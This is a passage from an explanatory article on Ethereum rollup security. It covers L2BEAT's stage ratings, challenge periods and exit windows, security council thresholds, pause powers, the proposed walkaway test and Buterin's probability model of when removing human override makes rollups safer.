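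The one-day part is based on a simplified model. In an earlier discussion post, L2BEAT assumed that the challenger needed to land only one transaction, which would extend the challenge period back to seven days. A full dispute on Arbitrum takes about 60 transactions, and the April announcement does not require such an extension. The four-day part is based on one historical episode plus a safety margin, and L2BEAT had written in that discussion that nobody had studied these network attacks systematically. A commenter objected that attackers would combine tactics, perhaps flooding a challenger's computer and then pushing the transaction out of the waiting pool, while bribing builders throughout. Putting the two periods end to end answers part of this objection, but a disruption longer than four days would use up some of the day set aside for outbidding bribes.

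L2BEAT named five Stage 1 rollups that could now shorten their periods: Arbitrum One, Base, OP Mainnet, Ink and Unichain. Arbitrum One was already below the old minimum. Its developers had set the period in blocks, assuming slower blocks than Ethereum now produces, so the intended seven days had become 6 days 8 hours. L2BEAT had not changed Arbitrum One's grade while it considered lowering the minimum. The rollup's period was still 6 days 8 hours in October 2026.

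A shorter challenge period also changes some exit windows. In the earlier example of a ten-day L1 timelock, cutting the period from seven days to five would lengthen the window from two and a half days to four and a half. On Arbitrum the window would stay at ten days, because the upgrade message and the withdrawal would both arrive sooner.

### A formal model of leaving in time

The subtraction gives the right exit window only if the forced transaction goes through within its maximum delay. Chaliasos and colleagues tested that assumption for rollups that use validity proofs. They described the L1 contracts in Alloy, a specification language whose software searches for sequences of events that violate a stated property. Their model assumes that Ethereum and the cryptography work, but that users, operators and administrators may all be malicious.

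The basic property is that every new block the rollup finalises must include the transaction at the head of the forced transaction queue. An operator who refuses to process Ben's transaction therefore cannot finalise anything else either. The researchers call this weak liveness because the rollup either processes Ben's transaction eventually or stops, which means a hostile operator can still freeze everyone's money.

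They then added upgrades that take effect as soon as a timeout expires, which is how they describe the safest practice at the time. Since Alloy can't reason about every possible upgrade, they used one kind as a stand-in, a change to a blacklist of transactions the rollup must refuse. Alloy found a sequence that breaks it:

1. A user submits a forced transaction, which goes to the head of the queue.
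2. The administrators announce an upgrade that blacklists this transaction, and the timeout expires.
3. The upgrade takes effect while the transaction is still in the queue.
4. The rules now require the next block to include the transaction and also forbid it, so the rollup can never finalise another block.

The researchers also describe a simpler attack that needs no blacklist. An attacker fills the queue with transactions, and users behind them are still waiting when the upgrade takes effect. This can happen even if every user acts within the notice period and the published exit window is a respectable seven days. A longer timeout does not rule it out.

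In their repair, administrators announce the upgrade on L1, and users may submit forced transactions until the timeout. The contract then stops accepting new ones, and the operator has to clear the queue before the upgrade can take effect. Alloy found no case under this design in which an upgrade overtook a transaction submitted in time. However, an attacker could delay an urgent fix by filling the queue before the timeout.

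The guarantee is narrower than a proof because Alloy checks all possibilities only up to a chosen size. In one of the researchers' examples, that means ten objects of each kind and sequences of up to twenty steps. The researchers rely on the common experience that most design errors show up in small cases. They also checked a design, so a rollup could still implement it wrongly. The model's timeout is an event with no length, so the model can't show whether seven days are enough. The guarantee also ends when the rollup has finalised a user's transaction, but a departing user must still collect the money on L1 before new code governs it.

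The usual exit-window figure leaves out the length of the queue. Chaliasos and colleagues hoped that L2BEAT would add their properties to its site. L2BEAT describes much the same problem in its remarks on Taiko, but as an unresolved edge case, not a condition of the grade.

### When the window does not help

An exit window measures how long users have to leave, whether or not any of them know that they should. Fraud proofs need only one honest challenger to protect every other user, but to leave, each user has to hear about the upgrade, understand it and sign a withdrawal. A watchdog can warn users, but it can't withdraw their money for them. A seven-day window gives no effective protection to someone who checks their balance once a month, and a thirty-day window gives them little if the announcement looks like routine maintenance.

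If the alarm does spread, many people will try to leave at once. IPTF, which publishes design guidance for institutions on an Ethereum site, warns that fees on L1 would jump and that users who hold no ether there could not leave. IPTF's example of a withdrawal from a private rollup uses about 300,000 units of gas, Ethereum's measure of computing work. Assuming that a block holds 60 million units, Ethereum could process about 200 such exits per block, or 1.44 million a day, if nobody else used it. A seven-day window would allow about ten million exits, or one million if only a tenth of the space were available. Many rollups would need fewer exits than that. But rising fees would shut out the smallest accounts long before the space ran out, because a user with $25 in a rollup would lose money by paying a $40 fee to withdraw it.

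Some assets cannot leave, however long the window is. If Ana lends her ether through an application on the rollup, she holds a claim on the application, and a borrower may have the ether. She can force a transaction asking for it back, but the application cannot pay until borrowers repay. If the operator has stopped altogether, some rollups let users withdraw by proving their balance directly to the L1 contract. For loans, vaults and shares in trading pools, this requires an extra contract that translates the position into an amount of money, and IPTF reports that most applications have none. Tokens created on the rollup itself may have no L1 deposit to withdraw.

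Long windows can also outlast the data that users need. To prove a balance without the operator's help, a user must reconstruct it from the data the rollup posted on L1. Most rollups post this data in a cheap form that Ethereum nodes delete after about 18 days. A user who tried to prove a balance this way late in a thirty-day window would depend on someone else's archive.

According to IPTF, two banks that share a rollup may reasonably accept upgrades without an exit window if both hold keys to the multisig, because legal recourse limits their losses. But it considers it essential that ordinary users can exit without anyone's cooperation. People who cannot leave an AI system would have to rely on something closer to the banks' arrangement, with a say in the change or legal recourse afterwards.

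## Security councils: thresholds, pauses and emergency powers

Users who cannot leave in time depend on other people to stop a bad change. On the larger rollups, this is the job of a security council, which can usually also replace the code without notice. L2BEAT accepts this at Stage 1 if the council meets its minimum size and 75% threshold. The threshold protects users from harmful council decisions, but it can also make it harder for the council to step in when users need it.

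### Where the 75% comes from

L2BEAT's first rules, which it replaced in December 2023, were much weaker. Half of the members could approve an upgrade if at least two of the signers came from outside the organisation behind the rollup. Donno's *深度解读 L2 Stages 框架与安全委员会新标准*, a Chinese translation of L2BEAT's explanation of the change, points out that an attacker who already controlled the insiders had to corrupt only two more people, however large the council was. It also cites the Oasis court order and a clash between Chinese law enforcement and the team behind Multichain, a bridge. People in one organisation or jurisdiction face the same legal pressure, so they are hard to count as independent.

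To find a better threshold, Donno models the proof system as extra council members who always vote against overriding it. In a 7-of-8 council, seven members must sign to override the proof system, so two can prevent it by refusing. Adding five imaginary members who never sign turns this into a 7-of-13 council, which decides by ordinary majority. An override still takes seven real signatures, and two real refusals still block it, because together with the five imaginary refusals they make seven, a majority. The five imaginary members are the proof system's "virtual votes", which make up 5/13, or 38.5%, of the total.

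The general formulas are:

virtual votes = threshold − (size − threshold + 1)

proof system's share = virtual votes / (size + virtual votes)

The part in brackets is the blocking minority. In a 6-of-8 council, three members can block, so the proof system has 6 − 3 = 3 virtual votes out of 8 + 3 = 11, or 27.3%. Lowering the threshold to 5-of-8 raises the blocking minority to four and leaves the proof system with one virtual vote out of nine.

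| Council | Blocking minority | Virtual votes | Proof system's share | At least a quarter? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5-of-8 | 4 | 1 | 1/9 = 11.1% | No |
| 6-of-8 | 3 | 3 | 3/11 = 27.3% | Yes |
| 8-of-11 | 4 | 4 | 4/15 = 26.7% | Yes |
| 8-of-12 | 5 | 3 | 3/15 = 20.0% | No |
| 9-of-12 | 4 | 5 | 5/17 = 29.4% | Yes |
| 14-of-20 | 7 | 7 | 7/27 = 25.9% | Yes |
| 133-of-200 | 68 | 65 | 65/265 = 24.5% | No |
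| 134-of-200 | 67 | 67 | 67/267 = 25.1% | Yes |

L2BEAT requires the proof system to have at least a quarter of the votes, because it wants Stage 1 to lie midway between control by operators and control by code. The proof system has no votes if the council decides by bare majority, and slightly less than half if the council needs every signature (7 of 15 votes with eight members, for example). A quarter is about halfway between the two. The old minimum, 4-of-8, gave the proof system minus one vote, since four members could override the code and it took five to stop them.

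For large councils a lower percentage is enough. Size plus virtual votes always comes to 2 × threshold − 1, so the condition that the share is at least a quarter can be rearranged as:

threshold ≥ (2/3 × size) + 1/2

For eight members the right-hand side is 5.83, so the council needs six signatures, or 75%. For 200 members it is 133.8, so the council needs 134, or 67%. The extra half and the rounding up matter less as the council grows, so the required percentage falls towards two thirds without reaching it. L2BEAT expects councils to stay small, so it adopted a flat 75% for simplicity. From eleven members up, the flat rule is sometimes stricter than the formula. An 8-of-11 threshold gives the proof system more than a quarter, but at 72.7% it fails the flat rule.

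The choice of a quarter is a judgment about what "midway" should mean, and the arithmetic would work just as well with a fifth or a third. The formula also leaves out how likely the code is to have a bug and how likely members are to be corrupted, which together determine whether a higher threshold makes users safer.

It also counts members without measuring how independent they are. L2BEAT judges independence case by case. Bankless' *Keeping L2s Honest* requires at least 26% of members to be independent of the core team, so that insiders cannot approve an upgrade alone.

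Base, the rollup started by the US exchange Coinbase, publishes enough about its council to show what such a judgment involves. An upgrade needs approval from nine of twelve parties, which are Coinbase, six other organisations and five individuals. As of February 2026, five of the eleven parties other than Coinbase were based in the United States. With Coinbase, that makes six parties to which a US court could easily issue orders. Six could block an upgrade, which takes only four, but could not force one through, so an order like the one against Oasis would not be sufficient on its own. Commercial independence looks weaker. The eleven include a former Coinbase lawyer, a former core developer of Base and several companies whose products run on Base. Base requires members to disclose conflicts of interest and to sign a message at regular intervals to show that they still have their keys.

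### When users need the council to act

A 75% threshold makes it hard for a security council to do harm, but equally hard for it to stop harm that someone else is doing. For a while, L2BEAT's rules did not account for this.

L2BEAT's *Stages update* uses OP Mainnet, Optimism's own rollup, as its example. OP Mainnet's fraud proof system normally let anyone post a state root and anyone challenge it. In case the system had bugs, a multisig run by the Optimism Foundation could switch it to a permissioned version, in which only the foundation could post or challenge state roots. Bugs did turn up, and the fallback came into use on 16 August 2024, about two months after the normal version went live. L2BEAT had allowed this fallback at Stage 1 because the security council could cancel any false state root before the challenge period ended, with signatures from ten of its thirteen members.

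That reasoning assumed that the council would act. L2BEAT later described how the foundation could have stolen every deposit:

1. Switch to the permissioned version, so that nobody outside the foundation can challenge a state root.
2. Bribe four council members to do nothing.
3. Post a false state root that assigns the deposits to the foundation.
4. Wait seven days for the challenge period to run out.
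5. Withdraw everything.

The nine honest members could see this happening but would be one signature short of stopping it. The four who took the bribe would not have to sign anything and could claim to have been asleep or travelling. A stricter threshold would have made matters worse, because with a 13-of-13 council the foundation would have had to bribe only one person.

L2BEAT responded with a general principle, announced in January 2025 and in force since 31 July 2025. It requires that, bugs aside, compromising at least 75% of the security council be the only way to block withdrawals indefinitely or push through a false one. The old arrangement at OP Mainnet did not meet this requirement because the foundation and 31% of the council were enough. In applying the principle, L2BEAT assumes that if anyone with enough money or hardware may post state roots, at least one party will always do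 so, though not necessarily fairly. That party might still leave out a particular user's withdrawal, so a rollup also needs a way to force the transaction in.

If harm would otherwise take a full council to reverse, it must either end by itself or be reversible by a small group of members. The council's threshold determines the size of that group. On a 9-of-12 council, four members must be enough to undo the harm, so that an attacker has to win over nine of the twelve to make it permanent. If undoing it took five, the attacker would need only eight. For the same reason, when only approved parties may use fraud proofs, L2BEAT accepts the restricted list of challengers at Stage 1 only if the council's members are on it.

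Optimism's *Stage 1 Roles and Requirements* describes the design that replaced the old one. A role called the Guardian, which only the security council may hold, can now choose which version of the fraud proofs counts and cancel individual disputes. The foundation can still trigger a temporary pause alone. Upgrades need signatures from both the council and the foundation, so the council cannot repair the contracts if the foundation refuses to sign. Under the Stage 1 principle, this veto doesn't count against a rollup, because refusing an upgrade neither steals nor freezes anything while the code works.

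The principle covers only the powers that a rollup's own operators have. dYdX v3, the exchange's earlier rollup, held only USDC, a dollar token whose issuer, Circle, could in practice have prevented any user from withdrawing. L2BEAT still rated the rollup Stage 1, because dYdX itself could not block withdrawals even by shutting down completely. L2BEAT argues that users accept Circle's power when they choose to hold USDC, on any chain. It took the same view of Kinto, a rollup that admitted only users who had passed an identity check, because the firms doing the checks could stop a withdrawal but the operators could not. L2BEAT conceded that a Stage 1 label could mislead people about such chains and proposed marking them visually as "appchains".

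### Filters and pauses

L2BEAT applies the same principle to transaction filters and pauses. On ZKsync Era, a rollup with validity proofs, the administrator could add a transaction filter, a contract that rejects transactions based on their sender, recipient, amount or content. The security council or the token holders could remove the filter through an upgrade, though L2BEAT calls this process long and poorly defined. A blocking minority of the council could prevent the removal, so the administrator and a few bribed members could censor someone indefinitely. L2BEAT concluded that under the new principle ZKsync Era could not be Stage 1.

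ZKsync's council also had emergency freezes, which are less of a problem. According to the security firm OpenZeppelin (2024), the twelve members could impose a "soft" freeze of up to 12 hours, with a threshold set anywhere from one to nine signatures. A "hard" freeze of up to seven days took nine signatures, as did lifting a freeze early. An emergency upgrade needed the agreement of the council, a group called the Guardians and the ZK Foundation. Lower thresholds gave the signers less power. A freeze also expired even if nine members were not available to lift it, whereas the filter stayed in place until someone removed it.

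Letting a small group pause a rollup allows a faster response when somebody discovers a bug, since a thief may need only minutes to exploit it and nine people in different time zones may take hours to sign. Donno recommends a low threshold for pausing, a high one for overriding the proof system, and surprise drills to find out whether members can sign in time. A small group with the power to pause could, however, keep the rollup paused indefinitely.

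Scroll, another rollup with validity proofs, let a small multisig pause it indefinitely. The pause also disabled the L1 function that lets users force transactions, so a borrower on Scroll could neither withdraw nor add collateral to protect a loan. L2BEAT accepted this under the old rules because a majority of the council could revoke the multisig's pausing power. The arrangement fails the new principle because a blocking minority could have kept the pause in place forever. Scroll responded by giving the power to unpause to a multisig made up of a minority of the council.

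Optimism's software relies instead on the three-month expiry that also limits pauses at Shape, and nobody can pause again until the Guardian resets the mechanism. L2BEAT treats this as an infinite cooldown. Without a cooldown, someone could keep a pause going forever by renewing it every three months. Whoever holds the pause power can still reach six months by pausing a single rollup and then, just before that pause expires, triggering a separate one that covers every rollup with the same settings. Users can force transactions on the rollup throughout, so Ana could repay a loan or close a position, but she could not withdraw the money to L1.

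L2BEAT allows temporary freezes so that a team can react quickly to a threat by pausing the system and handing control to the security council. This explains a short pause better than one of six months, which is a long time for users to be locked out of their savings. L2BEAT acknowledges in its notes on edge cases that even a million-year pause would technically be temporary and that the rules need an upper limit, but the published criteria do not contain one. The result is somewhat odd, because a rollup that can be frozen for six months can reach Stage 1, while one with an upgrade path outside the council that leaves users six days to exit stays at Stage 0.

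The powers to pause and to upgrade are more dangerous together. If a small team could pause withdrawals for three months and upgrade the contracts after a ten-day delay, it could pause first and then upgrade while users couldn't withdraw. L2BEAT therefore says that the delay on any upgrade path outside the council must also account for the length of the pause. The standard design of Optimism's software avoids this problem because every upgrade needs the council's approval.

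An operator can also cause the equivalent of a pause by doing nothing. Scroll's operator could ignore forced transactions until a safety mechanism opened block production to everyone. L2BEAT argues that if this takes seven days, it should grade the delay like a seven-day pause.

### What if the council never acts?

Starknet, a rollup with validity proofs developed by StarkWare, met the Stage 1 principle in a way that L2BEAT came to regret allowing. Starknet had a channel for sending messages from L1, but the operator could choose which messages to process, so it did not count as a forced transaction mechanism. Instead of building one, Starknet registered two operators. One was a single account that ran the rollup in normal times, and the other was a multisig that could act with three of the security council's twelve signatures. If the regular operator stopped or censored someone, three council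 members could process the transactions themselves. Permanently blocking a user would require ten of the twelve members to refuse, which is well over 75% of the council.

In its *Stage 1 requirements update*, a proposal from the second half of 2025, L2BEAT doubted that three council members could step in for the operator to help censored users. Running a prover for a large rollup takes a lot of hardware and coordination, and it was not clear that they could manage it in time. Even if they could, the regular operator might frontrun them by getting its own update onto Ethereum first each time. Nor had anyone specified how a censored user would reach the council. Starknet's documentation lists the affiliations of its twelve council members, which include StarkWare itself and the security firms Zellic and Hypernative, and presents the council as a way to respond to a security incident "within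 minutes". The council could plausibly sign a pause that quickly, but that requires much less than running the rollup.

Kinto and Scroll had arrangements similar to Starknet's. Any one of Kinto's eight council members could challenge a false state root, so theft was possible only if none of them challenged it, but outsiders couldn't challenge at all. Scroll's unpausing multisig also relied on a minority of the council being alert. L2BEAT wrote that more projects were using such arrangements to reach Stage 1, and that fewer seemed interested in improving their proof systems or building forced transactions. It had foreseen the loophole in January 2025 and left it open after discussions with the projects.

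L2BEAT proposed a "walkaway test", under which the Stage 1 principle "must hold even if the Security Council is permanently inactive". The council could still upgrade the contracts and respond to emergencies, but the ordinary safety of deposits and withdrawals could not depend on it. Affected projects would have six months to adapt.

Passing the test costs some rollups more than others. Kinto used an older version of Arbitrum's fraud proofs, which attackers can stall for a long time if anyone is allowed to challenge. Arbitrum's newer system, BoLD, handles open participation by requiring large deposits from participants, so its developers discourage smaller chains from using it. A small rollup might therefore have no cheap way to operate without its council.

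L2BEAT listed Arbitrum One, Base, OP Mainnet and Ink as rollups that already passed. That is questionable for the ones built on Optimism's software. If the council that controls Shape's pause switch also controls OP Mainnet's contracts, the module that hands an inactive council's account to the foundation applies there too, and the foundation could upgrade the code alone after a few months of council inactivity. The proposal discusses proofs, forced transactions and the expiring pause but not this module. It would need a separate rule on whether a council's successor counts as "the council".

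The main objection came from Starknet's community forum, where *Feedback and Counterproposal on L2Beat's Stage 1 Requirements Proposed Update* argues that surviving without a council belongs at Stage 2. It suggests leaving Stage 1 as it is and adding a third stage above it. The proposed ladder asks for a little less trust in the council at each step:

| | Current rules | With the walkaway test | Counterproposal |
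| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stage 1 | A minority of the council may have to step in to protect users | Users are safe if the council does nothing | As under the current rules |
| Stage 2 | At least 30 days to exit; council limited to bugs provable on chain | Unchanged | Users are safe if the council does nothing; several parties share the ordering of transactions |
| Stage 3 | None | None | Users are safe even from a malicious council |

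The counterproposal's one argument unrelated to labels is that a forced transaction can take many hours, while applications can seize a borrower's collateral within seconds of a price fall. Someone trying to save a loan therefore benefits more from having several independent parties who order transactions than from guaranteed inclusion the next day. L2BEAT's Stage 1 rules give no credit for having several such parties. But the counterproposal is too pessimistic in describing the current rule as relying on an honest majority of the council. The July 2025 principle already requires the rollup to survive as long as a blocking minority is honest. The counterproposal also comes from the forum of Starknet, the project with the most to lose, which would have dropped to Stage 0 under the test unless it built what L2BEAT was asking for.

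Both sides rank the stages in the same order. A system that relies on a working council ranks lowest, one that is safe without a working council ranks higher, and one that is safe even against a hostile council ranks highest. The two sides disagree about whether a system that relies on a working council deserves a grade above Stage 0.

L2BEAT does not appear to have settled the matter in 2026. As of late October 2026, its forum index, *Methodology & Framework*, shows one reply to the proposal and no activity in the thread after 22 December 2025. The rules it announced in February for proving systems still make an exception for projects where a minority of the council does the proving, which would be pointless if it had adopted the test. In April it changed the minimum challenge period for Stage 1 but not the council rules. In June its page on Starknet still showed Stage 1, with a notice that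 the project "does not pass the walkaway test", so anyone who looks only at the stage will miss the weakness.

### Councils that can only cancel

Another way to limit a council is to let it block changes but not make them. The Ethereum Name Service (ENS), which gives accounts readable names, is run by its token holders. Proposals they approve wait in a timelock before taking effect, and the ENS security council's only power is to cancel a proposal during that wait. The current council's two-year mandate was due to end in 2026, and katherine.eth (2026), in *Election of the New ENS DAO Security Council*, asked token holders to choose eight successors from fourteen candidates.

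Five of the eight members would have to agree to cancel a proposal. This 62.5% threshold would fail L2BEAT's test for a council that can upgrade a rollup, but five corrupt members here could only keep the code as it is, not install new code and take anyone's assets. They could still do damage by cancelling every proposal, including urgent repairs, so the rules for removing members matter more than the threshold. The new terms add a procedure for removing members who exceed their mandate, a contract with the ENS Foundation and background checks. The ballot includes an option called "none below", and a candidate who loses to it in a head-to-head count cannot join, even if that leaves a seat empty.

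A rater would still want to check the contracts. The proposal's last step gives the council's multisig the "proposer role" on the timelock, and the name suggests that the holder can schedule changes as well as cancel them. If the code allows this, only the members' legal agreement limits them to cancelling. Unlike a restriction in the code, that agreement would not stop a thief with five keys.

A council of this kind suits a system whose main danger is a bad decision by its voters. It would not have helped Optimism in August 2024, because the danger then came from a bug in code that was already running, and cancelling pending changes would not have fixed it.

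### Bugs that the chain can prove

At Stage 2, a council may still repair a rollup immediately, but only when the L1 contracts themselves can verify that something is broken. L2BEAT calls such bugs "adjudicable" and uses Polygon zkEVM, a rollup with validity proofs, as its example.

A batch of transactions applied to a given ledger has only one correct result. If the verifier accepts two proofs that show the same batch leading to different ledgers, at least one proof is false and the proof system has a bug. The contract can detect this by comparing the two results, without knowing which proof is wrong. On Polygon zkEVM, such a pair puts the rollup into an "emergency mode". L2BEAT allows an instant upgrade in such cases, but every other unwanted upgrade must leave users at least 30 days to exit. A council that wanted to steal the deposits could not avoid this delay just by declaring an emergency,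 because it would have to produce two contradictory proofs that the verifier accepts.

This test catches only some bugs. If the program that defines the rollup's rules contains an error, every proof will repeat it and no two will contradict each other. A bug that makes it impossible to prove anything would stop the rollup without producing a contradiction. A mistake in the contract that holds the deposits would not produce one either, since the proofs may be sound. The test can also trigger the emergency mode too late. A thief needs only one forged proof, but the contradiction appears only when somebody submits a true proof for the same batch, and the thief may have withdrawn the money by then.

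Bugs that people find by reading the code are even harder to handle. If OP Mainnet had been at Stage 2 in August 2024, nobody could have switched off its faulty fraud proofs based on a report alone. The developers would have had to demonstrate the flaw on chain, perhaps by exploiting it themselves, or publish a repair and wait at least 30 days while anyone could study what it fixed. Buterin accepted this risk when he first proposed the stages.

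Aztec, a rollup that keeps transactions private, went further in June 2026. Its token holders voted to revoke ownership of the rollup's contract, and L2BEAT now lists it at Stage 2. The Defiant's *Aztec Reaches L2Beat Stage 2 After Governance Revokes Rollup Contract Ownership* reports that the code can no longer change and no administrator can override it. The article describes this as a condition of Stage 2, but L2BEAT's rules also allow a contract to be upgradeable if users get 30 days to exit first. Earlier that month, thieves had drained about $2.1 million from a contract belonging to Aztec Connect, a predecessor that had closed three years before. The new rollup has separate code, so the theft is not evidence of a flaw in it. If someone does find a flaw, no council can step in, and users will have to rely on an escape hatch that lets them withdraw to Ethereum without the operators' help,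 though nobody can repair the escape hatch's code either.

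## When removing human override makes a system safer

Aztec's token holders gave up the power to repair their rollup so that nobody could use it against users. Whether this made users safer depends on whether the code was more likely to fail than the people who could have overridden it. *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense* (Buterin, 2025) compares these risks using a small probability model.

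### The model

Each council member has a 10% chance of being "broken", independently of the others. A broken member signs when a signature does harm and fails to sign when it would help. The proof system fails with probability p. At Stage 0 the council can overrule the proof system with four of seven signatures, and at Stage 1 with six of eight. At Stage 2 the council plays no part, because the model leaves out provable bugs.

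The chance that exactly k of n members are broken is C(n, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(n − k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k members from n. Adding up the harmful cases gives the failure chance at each stage:

- A Stage 0 rollup fails if at least four of the seven members are broken. The chance is 0.0025515 + 0.0001701 + 0.0000063 + 0.0000001 = 0.002728, or 0.2728%, however good the proofs are.
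- A Stage 1 rollup can fail in two ways. Six or more broken members can force through a false result by themselves, with probability 0.0000234. If the proof system fails, three broken members are enough, because the other five can't reach six signatures. That has probability 0.0381 × p. The total is 0.0381p + 0.0000234.
- A Stage 2 rollup fails whenever the proof system does, so its chance is p.

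| Chance that the proof system fails (p) | Stage 0 fails | Stage 1 fails | Stage 2 fails | Safest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.27% | 0.38% | 10% | Stage 0 |
| 1% | 0.27% | 0.040% | 1% | Stage 1 |
| 0.1% | 0.27% | 0.0062% | 0.1% | Stage 1 |
| 0.001% | 0.27% | 0.0024% | 0.001% | Stage 2 |

Buterin plots the three curves but doesn't state where they cross. Setting the formulas equal gives the crossover points, which are therefore derived figures and not his:

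Stage 0 = Stage 1: 0.002728 = 0.0381p + 0.0000234, so p ≈ 7.1%

Stage 1 = Stage 2: p = 0.0381p + 0.0000234, so p ≈ 0.0024%

If the proof system has more than a 7.1% chance of failing, users are safest with a council that can overrule it by simple majority. Below 0.0024%, or about one in 41,000, they are safest with no override. Between those thresholds, Stage 1 is safest. Six of eight council members almost never fail at once if their failures are independent, so a team would need to be extremely confident in its code to go to Stage 2.

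### Councils that fail together

Council members' failures are not independent. Buterin lists collusion, coercion and a hack that hits everyone in the same way as "common mode failures", and the court order against Oasis shows how one event can move several signers at once. He leaves this out of his formulas, but it is easy to add. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the whole council fails together, and that otherwise the members fail independently as before. The Stage 1 formula becomes:

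0.01 + 0.99 × (0.0381p + 0.0000234) = 0.0100 + 0.0377p

Stage 2 is now safer than Stage 1 if p is below about 1.04%. This limit on p for removing the override is more than 400 times higher than before, though the code has not changed. The table repeats the calculation for more and less reliable members.

| Each member's chance of failing | Independent failures: Stage 0 safest if p is above | Independent failures: Stage 2 safest if p is below | With a 1% chance of joint failure: Stage 2 safest if p is below |
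| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.63% | 1 in 36 billion | 1.00% |
| 10% | 7.1% | 0.0024% (1 in 41,000) | 1.04% |
| 20% | 15.8% | 0.15% (1 in 650) | 1.40% |

If council members fail independently, the Stage 2 crossover ranges over eight orders of magnitude, depending on a number that nobody has measured. If there is even a small chance that they fail together, their individual reliability hardly matters. The comparison is then roughly between the chance that the code fails and the chance that the council fails as a body, and adding members does little to reduce the council's chance of failure.

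The Stage 0 council probably has a higher risk of joint failure than the Stage 1 council, because Stage 1 requires enough members from outside the main organisation to block a decision and Stage 0 requires no outsiders. If both councils had the same 1% risk, joint failure would not move the boundary between the stages. If the risk is 2% for Stage 0 and 1% for Stage 1, Stage 1 is safer as long as p is below about a third. This supports Buterin's conclusion that Stage 0 "is pretty much never justified" and that rollups should launch at Stage 1 or higher.

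The model also treats a member who steals the same as one who disappears, but the difference is large when members fail together. If all eight members become unreachable, a Stage 1 rollup becomes a Stage 2 rollup, since the proofs keep running with nobody to override them. A 1% chance of this leaves the Stage 2 crossover unchanged at 0.0024%. Stage 1 is worse than Stage 2 only if the council signs the wrong thing. Bankless similarly argues that a proof system makes bribery harder, because an attacker has to pay council members to approve something rather than to do nothing.

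This holds only if the rollup doesn't need its council for everyday operation. On Starknet, for example, a censored user's only remedy is a few council members, so losing the council is a failure even if every proof is sound. The model assumes that every Stage 1 rollup is safe without its council, so it overstates the safety of those that would fail L2BEAT's walkaway test.

### Where the inputs could come from

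Buterin calls his assumptions "very imperfect" and gives no evidence for the 10% figure. He also doesn't say what period it covers, and a 10% chance per decade is only about 1% a year. Anyone using the model has to estimate the chances of failure for the people and the code over the same period.

A council that holds surprise drills, or key checks like Base's, can count how often members fail to respond. It has no such test for corruption, the failure that matters most to the choice between Stage 1 and Stage 2. The incident record doesn't help much either, since a 1% annual risk could easily go unseen over the three years and 22 projects that Ishmaev and colleagues covered.

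Proof systems have the same problem. To be 95% confident that a proof system's yearly chance of failing is below 1.04%, one would need nearly 290 rollup-years without a failure, such as 29 rollups running the same code for ten years. To show that it is below 0.0024% would take about 123,000 rollup-years. Rollups that share code also share its bugs, so the 29 rollups would not be independent trials. No operating record can therefore show that a rollup is below the 0.0024% threshold, and a team that claims it is relies on audits, mathematical proofs about its code, and judgment.

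The existing evidence is also easy to misread. OP Mainnet switched off its normal fraud proofs because people had found bugs in them, but no thief had used those bugs. In the model, p should cover only the cases in which the code would lose or freeze users' money if nobody overrode it. Counting bugs would overstate p because some bugs never lead to that, while counting thefts would understate it by leaving out bugs that friendly researchers found first.

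The 3.8% chance that the Stage 1 council fails to rescue a broken proof system is probably too low, because it assumes that any six honest members can sign in time. Buterin suggests letting any single council member delay withdrawals by one or two weeks while the others assemble. This solves the speed problem, but it also lets one broken member hold up everyone's withdrawals for no reason. If each of the eight members has a 10% chance of being broken, there is a 57% chance (1 − 0.9^8) that at least one of them is. Making the delay expire and preventing its immediate renewal would limit the harm to a nuisance.

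### Two proof systems and a council to break ties

Buterin prefers a third option to trusting one piece of code or letting people overrule it. The rollup runs two independent proof systems, perhaps one with fraud proofs and one with validity proofs. When they agree, their result stands and the council can't overrule it. When they disagree, the council chooses between the two answers but can't substitute its own. The design is called 2-of-3 because a result needs the support of two of the three parties, which are the two proof systems and the council.

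For users to lose money, either both proof systems must fail, or one must fail and the council must then pick the wrong answer. If each proof system fails with probability p and the council picks wrongly with probability t, the failure chance is:

p² + 2p(1 − p)t

If each of the two proof systems has a failure chance of p = 1%, and a council of seven breaks ties by majority with a 1% chance that its members fail together, the council's total chance of picking wrongly is 1.27%. The rollup's failure chance is then 0.0001 + 0.0198 × 0.0127, or about 0.035%. With the same inputs, a Stage 1 rollup with one proof system fails 1.04% of the time and a Stage 2 rollup fails 1% of the time. The design with two proof systems is nearly thirty times less likely to fail, mostly because the council can't act alone, so a corrupt council can steal nothing unless one of the proof systems also breaks.

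However, this calculation again assumes independent failures, this time in code. Two proof systems may share a reference program, a compiler or a misreading of the rules. If there is a 0.1% chance that a shared error makes both fail in the same way, the rollup's failure chance rises from 0.035% to about 0.135%, and the shared error accounts for most of that risk. Adding a second proof system from the same team therefore reduces the risk by much less than calculated.

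A rollup can also require both human approval and a valid proof. *Improving Aztec Block Production* describes a design in which a committee must attest that a block is valid before anyone can publish it and prove it on L1. The post calls this "training wheels for a rollup utilizing a novel proof system". An attacker who finds a way to prove an invalid block still needs the committee's signatures. If each safeguard fails 1% of the time and the failures are independent, an invalid block gets through only 0.01% of the time. However, either safeguard can stop the rollup by itself, so the design reduces the risk of theft but increases the risk of a freeze. The committee cannot replace any code, so it is more like the ENS council than a council that can upgrade a rollup.

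*Native rollups* proposes that Ethereum itself check a rollup's transactions. The rollup would call a function built into Ethereum, and validators would either run the transactions through their own software or check a proof of the result. Validators use several programs written by different teams, so a bug in one need not decide the outcome. The rollup would no longer need fraud proofs, validity circuits or a security council for this part of its work. The proposal calls the result "by construction bug-free", which makes sense only because Ethereum's own behaviour would define the right answer. The rollup would still have its own code for ordering transactions, handling deposits and forcing transactions in. That code could contain bugs, and somebody might still have the power to change it.

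### A grade of control

Under the model, a higher stage can be less safe. A rollup with p = 10% fails 0.27% of the time at Stage 0 and 10% of the time at Stage 2, about 37 times as often, so a user who reads the stages as safety ratings would choose the riskier one.

L2BEAT's explainer states that decentralisation is a proxy for security only if a team gives up control when its operators become a greater risk than its bugs. But teams have other reasons to give up control, and one that wants a high rating may do so before its code is ready. The stronger the incentive from the ratings, the less a high stage indicates about the team's confidence in its proofs. Buterin warns against moving to Stage 2 early, especially if the work takes effort away from strengthening the proof system.

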